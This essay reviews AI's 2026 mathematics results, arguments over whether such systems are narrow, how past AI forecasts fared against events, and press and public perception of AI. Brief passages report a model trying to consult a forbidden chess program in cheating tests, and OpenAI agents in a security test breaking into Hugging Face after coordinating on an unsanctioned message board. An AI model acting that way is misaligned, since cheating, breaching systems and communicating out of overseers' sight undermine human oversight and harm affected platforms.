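Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working with internal versions of the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard formula. For primes up to x, once x is above a few thousand, the error is always less than about

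√x × ln(x) / 25

For x = 1,000,000, this allows an error of about 550. The formula gives 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the actual error is 130. People had checked many such cases, but only a proof covers every x. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that this proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of Lean. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

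Between these two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. It had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, which is roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues guessed very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even at $1,000 each, 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million, less than a third of the $15 million or more spent on the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier.

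A company that picks its own problems can make its model look good, so a count based on an independent list is better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. A passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) extends the count to the top 300, of which 95 were solved in 2026. People working without AI solved seven of them, and AI systems, with or without people, solved the other 88.

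Mentions measure fame, not difficulty or importance. Still, mathematicians wrote most of them before any machine had solved the problems, so nobody could adjust the ranking afterwards. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) had judged that mathematics was probably speeding up but was hard to benchmark, and suggested using existing lists for this reason.

### Whether "narrow" still applied

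Yudkowsky's question about Deep Blue applies here too. The results could mean that AI has become much more general, or that finding proofs was easier for machines than people thought. If the results came from programs that could only do mathematics, the second reading would be quite plausible.

The results mostly came from general models. OpenAI said the August results came from an internal version of its next major model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. That model also tried to consult a forbidden chess program in the cheating tests by Phan and colleagues. The October results came from an unreleased internal model, and OpenAI said that almost all of them took one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Alpöge also used Claude models rather than a dedicated theorem prover. The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker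 evidence about what one general model can do, because about 10,000 agents worked on it together for 88 hours, according to Live Science.

The premise that the machine does only one thing was true of Deep Blue and AlphaGo but is false of these systems. Their 372 results were also fairly varied, covering most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, and djbinder found that counterexamples were slightly rarer among AI results than among human ones.

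But a general model can be much better at one subject than at others, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because, as in Go, a computer can score each attempt. Progress can be uneven even within mathematics. By March 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt was arguing, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that this unevenness might last. A 6% success rate on major open problems is compatible with that view, though it also shows that an uneven system can solve some of them.

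### Aaronson and the promise to be alarmed

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought that sceptics of his generation had made a promise and should now keep it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) recalled that around 2006 he and many colleagues used to say AI could not take over the world without plenty of warning. People would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve major mathematical problems, even the million-dollar ones. When that happened, they said, "*that* will be the time to panic!"

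The warning signs about containment had also arrived. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* had described an AI trying to break out of a lab as a typical "warning shot". Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

Aaronson criticized people who treat each new AI achievement as unsurprising and say that only the next one would impress them. He suggested imagining that the news of September 2026 had arrived twenty years earlier. He would have agreed then that it looked like the start of a runaway acceleration driven by AI, so he thinks he has to agree now.

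His account of the promise comes from memory, and he cites nothing that he or anyone else wrote in 2006. It is more believable than most such recollections because it embarrasses him, since he says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. But he says that even his most sceptical colleagues would have endorsed the promise, and they may remember it differently.

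A warning sign can also be badly chosen, even if someone has promised to heed it. Douglas Hofstadter was right to abandon chess as a warning sign. A mathematician could just as honourably break Aaronson's promise if the system that solved Navier–Stokes turned out to be useless at everything else, but the models of 2026 are useful for other things too.

The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

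Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research is reasonable, since much of that research also has results a computer can measure, such as how fast a program runs. Extending it to every field by 2030 also requires assuming either that automatic checking matters less than it seems to, or that AI systems doing AI research will soon find a way to make progress without it.

### Theorems and understanding

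Mathematicians were the first to feel the effects. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after the October release. Tim Santens had thought of one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". The group theorist Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field on the list of solved problems, about a year earlier than he had expected. He also noticed some people still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important.

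This last response looks like the AI effect. It would be more convincing from someone who had called the problems unimportant before October. Leech and colleagues also noted that the release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking, although AI systems made the ranking.

Others said that the results had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, agreed that he knew of no direct applications. One of the new algorithms improves on a standard method by too little for anyone to use it. But he thought that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some practical. That has often happened with pure mathematics, but it takes time and doesn't help us judge these papers now.

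In April, before the large results, the mathematician David Bessis published the most careful argument that proofs are a limited product. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) separates official mathematics, in which people derive theorems from axioms, from the private work of using intuition to decide which theorems to look for. He had already drawn this distinction in a book. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

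Bessis describes a theorem from one of his papers that was straightforward to state and shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true, and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture. The profession rewarded him for that result, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. A machine that proves theorems could therefore win all of the profession's prizes without doing the work he values most.

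Bessis wrote this beforehand, so he can't be accused of inventing a new standard to deny AI credit. His argument also suggests testing whether AI can produce concepts that mathematicians go on to use. The evidence so far is mixed. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. The trick came from a human, but applying it to two such different problems takes some of the intuition Bessis describes.

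In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, answered the stronger claim that mathematics exists only for human understanding. He admitted that he too fears for his job, but thought many of his colleagues were confusing that fear with the purpose of research. He wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

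Bessis was writing about what mathematics is for, not about whether AI is dangerous. If his distinction is relevant to the danger, it probably gives more reason for concern. Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 about machines that finish their work before people understand it. A correct proof that would take 14 years to read is a harmless example, but the same models may soon produce other kinds of work, such as software, in amounts people can't read either.

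### Longer forecasts

Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil had argued for long timelines well before these results, including on Patel's podcast in April 2025. His 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox also gives him a principled reason not to be too impressed by mathematics, since how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, whether the problem is chess or the Riemann hypothesis. But his estimate of a 20% chance of something enormous within about two years is not much comfort.

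Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stated their view in advance, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies are slow to change how they work and have good reason to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. AI methods can improve quickly without organisations adopting them any faster. Mathematics is a poor test of this view, because proving a theorem doesn't depend on customers, regulators or factories. The results of 2026 therefore don't confirm the view or count much against it. It will have to be judged by how quickly AI spreads through ordinary work.

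Yudkowsky roughly predicted the disagreement between Patel and Erdil, who considered the same flood of results and came away with estimates for general AI about ten years apart. He was less accurate about the tone. In his invented scenario, it was bold to say that general AI might be 15 years away, but by November 2026 that was close to what the more patient of the two men expected.

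## How expert forecasts compared with events

The disagreement between Patel and Erdil doesn't show which of them to trust, but many earlier forecasts can be checked. People have made forecasts about AI with specific dates since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The famous early forecasts mostly overestimated progress, while those of the past ten years more often underestimated it, by the widest margin in mathematics.

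### Early forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took almost four times as long. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within the same ten years. Arguably the first result that could count came in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. In 1965 Simon went further, predicting that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot.

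Some early forecasts were too hopeful, but at least one was accurate. In his 1959 lecture, Wiener said that friends who worked on chess machines expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, or between 1969 and 1984. Belle, a Bell Labs machine, earned the title of master from the United States Chess Federation in 1983, though some histories credit the program Cray Blitz, in 1981, instead. Both dates fall near the end of the range. The forecast was easier to get right because it gave a range instead of a single deadline and concerned master-level play rather than the world championship.

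Good credentials did not guarantee a good forecast. Armstrong and colleagues studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Some of them had built working computers, and they had divided the problem up sensibly, so Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. In 2014, when computers still handled ambiguous sentences badly, Armstrong and colleagues judged the 1965 criticisms by Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, to be far more accurate. Dreyfus would be judged much less accurate today, because he thought digital computers could not translate natural language.

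### Predictions collected from the literature

People may remember these forecasts only because they were so wrong or so right. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore searched the online literature for every AI prediction made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and colleagues found this pattern in predictions by experts and non-experts, and in those whose dates had already passed. With dates beyond 2100 excluded, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The researchers concluded that the predictions were little better than random guesses.

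The experts predicted dates decades apart, so they can't all be right. But this doesn't show that experts were as inaccurate as everyone else, because many of the dates were still in the future. Experts who publish such predictions may also differ from their colleagues.

Armstrong and colleagues blamed the forecasts' poor quality partly on a lack of feedback, because people who forecast human-level AI don't find out for decades how good their forecasts were. They also separated goals that need only hard work, whose dates a manager can often estimate, from goals that need new insight, such as resolving the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI's results of October 2026 came from running a model on thousands of open problems, so the timing of new insights may be easier to estimate when a company can pay for many attempts.

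### The milestones of the 2016 survey

A survey of a whole field depends less on who chooses to publish a prediction. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them answered in May and June 2016. Between 24 and 52 people estimated when each of 32 milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

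Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability of success rose over time, and then averaged the curves. The median forecast is the point at which the average reaches 50%. Adding six of these medians to the date of the survey gives the following:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | came 1 year sooner |
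| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | not clearly reached | at least 4 years late |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2023 | came 3 years sooner |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | open | not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | came 25 years sooner |
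| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and choose the theorems too | 2060 | 2026 for the proofs | came 34 years sooner, if it counts |

The dates for poker and the essay come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander graded the survey in 2023. The Putnam is a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

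The proofs of 2026 are good enough for top journals, but people mostly chose the problems, so on a strict reading the last milestone remains open. Robots have folded laundry in many demonstrations without clearly matching a shop employee's speed. Nobody is known to have met the Go condition, which limited the machine to about as many training games as a top human player has played. AlphaGo trained on tens of millions of games, while Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

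### How wording changes the score

The 2034 forecast for Go combines answers to two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for its chance of being reached within a set period, such as ten years. A consistent person would give matching answers, but the second version usually produced later dates. Alexander used only the first version, which gives the middle of 2024 for Go. That forecast was too optimistic, while the combined one still has eight years to run. For essays, the first version's forecast was exactly right and the combined one was three years too late.

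The way a question is asked has a larger effect on forecasts about AI in general. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who were asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those who were asked for the chance within set periods put it 34 years away.

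Combining the two versions of the question about tasks gave 2047. But when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. The later date makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks. They suggest that some respondents may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite instructions to ignore this. Those asked about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

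Wording also decides whether an event counts. The Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems show this well:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked its panel for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them, as it explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave 60% by 2040. They gave 20% by 2030, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.
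- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.
- isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI?*, asked other Metaculus users only whether AI would solve the next one, with no date for the solution. They put the chance at 38%.

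OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets the panel's wording, but it can't settle the Metaculus question about dates until a journal publishes it.

Another question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked the panel what share of its members would say that the world most closely matched each one. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a forecaster could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and that those panellists would be wrong. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The critic also mentioned an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of existential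 risk by a factor of 750,000.

### Why the grade depends on the year

In early 2023 the 2016 panel looked very good. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, when the experts had expected about 9. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 after Levermore changed two judgements. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if they had made every waiting time 1.5 times longer or shorter. Shuffling their forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, so they also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

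Alexander reached a similar verdict, with six milestones coming earlier than expected and six later. But Katja Grace had repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached came sooner than this panel expected. Several had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the panel expected this milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take 4 to 10 years.

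Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because someone who always puts a fairly hard task seven years away will seem accurate if it happens seven years after one of the surveys. The habit of putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years away could have the same cause.

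Unresolved forecasts distort the grades as well. Suppose experts forecast 2050 for ten tasks and are right on average, with five arriving earlier and five later. By 2026, two might have arrived, both at least 24 years early, with eight still open. Counting only the resolved cases would make the experts look far too cautious, because nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2050 was too early. The two largest errors in the milestone table are early arrivals like these, so they should not count as typical.

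Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to be solved in 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, with a median of about 2054. The Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months later. Someone who gives an event an even chance of happening within 30 years will normally give it very little chance of happening within two.

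### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

Probabilities for a fixed date avoid much of this problem, because somebody can score every forecast when the date arrives. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*

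The four outcomes below all surprised the forecasters. The first three are scores on standard tests for language models. The percentages are the chances each group had given the actual result.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
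| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is clear evidence that both groups expected slower progress, but it is weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. Better language models caused all four results, so a person who underestimated these models would have been wrong on all four questions.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or figures that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

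The institute's newer panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. METR measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked experts in April and May 2026 what this figure would be at the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

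Todd, who is also on the panel, graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

At the start of 2025, 421 volunteers forecast AI progress for the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the results. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (they forecast 62%, and the result was 82%) and somewhat too high on a programming test (88%, when the result was 80.9%). Most were junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to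 outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later forecast the test scores about as well, so accuracy over one year doesn't show whose longer-term forecast is right.

Some recent forecasts have been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic by a similar or larger amount. What they promised in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months. These errors are small compared with a miss of 28 years, but the forecasts also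 covered much shorter periods.

### Experts and lay forecasters

Experts have forecast more accurately than the public, at least over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also recruited educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the main participants. That result covers all 38 questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons. Experts also did better than the public on AI questions alone, according to Todd's comparison.

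The superforecasters' general skill did not help them much with AI. Their overall accuracy in the tournament was nearly the same as the experts', but they gave all four AI results lower probabilities than the experts did. They seem to have adjusted since. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

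None of this shows that experts can forecast human-level AI. Their answers agreed well for years, but they didn't have good evidence for the date. The median was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) also reports 2060, from a survey in late 2019. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

The 2016 answers also varied with where researchers had gone to university, which should not matter. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo people at everything in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America said 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's answer.

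Forecasts may also depend on who counts as an expert. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that a well-known earlier survey of 170 people included only 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. When he surveyed a broader group, the median forecasts were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, so the choice of experts made little difference here.

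### Mental and physical tasks

In 2023, researchers expected a robot to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years and AI to prove publishable theorems in 22, but AI proved such theorems first. Levermore had already noticed a similar pattern in the 2016 forecasts, with AI progressing faster than expected in writing and programming and slower in robotics.

Forecasters may generally underestimate how much longer it takes to build and test equipment than to improve software. The tournament offers limited support for this from outside AI, with only two examples. The same people who underestimated language models were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was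 0.01 million.

Games don't fit a simple division between mental and physical tasks. Levermore found that progress in game playing was also slower than expected. The clearest failed forecast in the 2016 survey was about Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The experts were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2023, but it did not.

Slow progress on Angry Birds may reflect a lack of interest. The survey asked what a leading laboratory *could* do within a year, but no leading laboratory had much reason to spend a year on the game. The same may be true of Go with only 50,000 training games. Many companies are trying to build robots that do housework, so slow progress with laundry is better evidence that the task is hard.

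### Forecasting a milestone and judging what it means

A forecaster can predict the date of an event correctly and still be wrong about its importance. Simon and Newell were wrong about when a program would win at chess, whereas Douglas Hofstadter was wrong about what it would need to win. The narrowness argument also depends mostly on what a success means, and hardly anyone has tested forecasters on that.

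The available evidence gives little reason to think that people with one of the two skills tend to have the other. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy about the near future and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. Epoch AI's 421 volunteers predicted most of the test scores well, but they predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the true figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some, but not most, of that error.

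In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay widely admired for its foresight. Its technical forecasts came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Nardo's explanation is that people predicted the technology by extending trends on a graph, which doesn't work for politics. This is plausible, though one essay is a small sample.

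Questions about meaning are also hard to score, because somebody has to decide the answer. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Members of the newer panel predict when more than half of the panel will agree that general AI exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in about 2050. Both are forecasts of other people's opinions, and if the AI effect leads those people to keep raising the standard, they could still deny that general AI exists long after machines have met the original definition.

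The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel of experts how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average answer rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while AI progress outpaced several of the panel's forecasts. The experts may have been stubborn, or they may have been sensible, because a high test score that arrives early does not show how much AI will have changed people's lives by 2040.

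## What the public saw and believed

Experts who called Deep Blue or AlphaGo narrow were often trying to calm the public. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because pollsters rarely asked about AI before 2015. Newspaper archives go back much further, and recent experiments show how people reason when they see a machine succeed or fail. The evidence suggests that many people worried even as prominent experts reassured them, and that concern in the United States jumped in 2023.

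### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. They kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI on a five-point scale. They also chose from a list any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better health care or people losing control of AI.

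A paragraph counted if at least one worker ticked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two ticks removed those mistakes but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The one-tick rule probably makes the totals too high, but it would create a false trend only if workers misread new articles more often than old ones.

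Fast and Horvitz studied what people associated with AI in each period by looking for subject keywords that were unusually common in articles about it. In the late 1980s these included space weapons and speech. Chess was among the keywords for 1995–1999, the period of Deep Blue's match, along with Mars and the Hubble telescope. The keywords for 2010–2015 included driverless vehicles, empathy and doomsday. A keyword could qualify by appearing in only two AI articles, so the lists show which subjects were distinctive of a period but not how much the newspaper wrote about them.

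The New York Times wrote little about AI in the 1990s. The share of its articles that mentioned AI was lowest in 1995 and did not climb steeply until late 2009, so Deep Blue's win in 1997 does not seem to have started a lasting rise in attention.

The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but the fear remained uncommon, with only 231 mentions in thirty years. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. It rose slightly near the end, but many of those later articles described past disappointments. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

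Newspaper writers at first worried that AI would fail, and later worried more about what would happen if it succeeded. Their articles rarely mentioned loss of control in the 1990s, but this doesn't show that experts kept the public calm. AI was then best known for missing its targets, which gave people little to fear, whatever experts said about chess.

Experts also helped raise the alarm. In 2009 the newspaper ran a front-page story about computer scientists who had met at Asilomar, California, to discuss whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz mention this story and the revival of neural networks as coming just before the rise in coverage, but don't claim to know what caused it. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he had some stake in how important it seemed.

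A newspaper's contents are only a rough guide to what its readers think, so Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. Reddit users are not typical of the public, but they were giving their own views.

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (2022), Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen extended the record to the end of 2020 and added the *Washington Post*. They read 1,039 articles on AI and automation, a tenth of a larger collection, and sorted them by the kind of story each told. Like Fast and Horvitz, they found more optimism than pessimism.

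Cools and colleagues called one of the darker stories "Kasparov syndrome" and considered it less dystopian than "Frankenstein's monster", in which people have already lost control. In "Kasparov syndrome", machines threaten to outclass people but often fall short because they are too "singular", meaning that they can do only one task well, so people keep their autonomy. The narrowness argument therefore did reach the public, though often as part of a story about people being overtaken.

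In a paper published in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cools and colleagues also suggested that coverage of AI might have passed its peak, because articles about AI and work, education and art had become less frequent after 2016 or 2017.

### The press after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The researchers found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

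A program then labelled the situations that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the monthly totals gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from the growth in the number of articles about AI.

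The later sentences about danger were also more likely to present AI itself as the source. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, which don't require general AI. Vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences.

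Not all coverage was grim. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most Swedish articles made no central argument about risk, and that those that did turned more to short-term risks than to long-term ones after ChatGPT's release. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) found that 22,230 articles from ten technology sites were positive on the whole, but that both positive and negative language became more common after 2022.

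### What people infer from a machine's success

Someone who hears that a machine has beaten Kasparov might conclude that it is clever at most things, or that it is good only at chess. In experiments with language models, people have made both kinds of inference.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

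For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues had to seek out pairs likely to change minds to have enough cases to study. They then trained a program on the responses to predict how people would react to new pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

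If people treat chess the same way, many could see without an expert's help that Deep Blue's win had little to do with driving a car. But beating a world champion is much more impressive than giving one correct answer, so the comparison may understate how much people infer from a famous win.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be strongly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Both findings can be true, because someone who already assumes that a machine is good at everything has little reason to revise that estimate after one more success.

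When people do generalise, they can become too confident. Participants who saw Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched the actual performance of eight models. For users who would rely on a model when more than 50% sure of its answer, expectations matched GPT-4 best, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who had to be 99% sure, expectations matched GPT-4 worst, but this result is weak because all eight models scored between 0.38 and 0.39.

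Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 problems from school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on easy and hard problems. But the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

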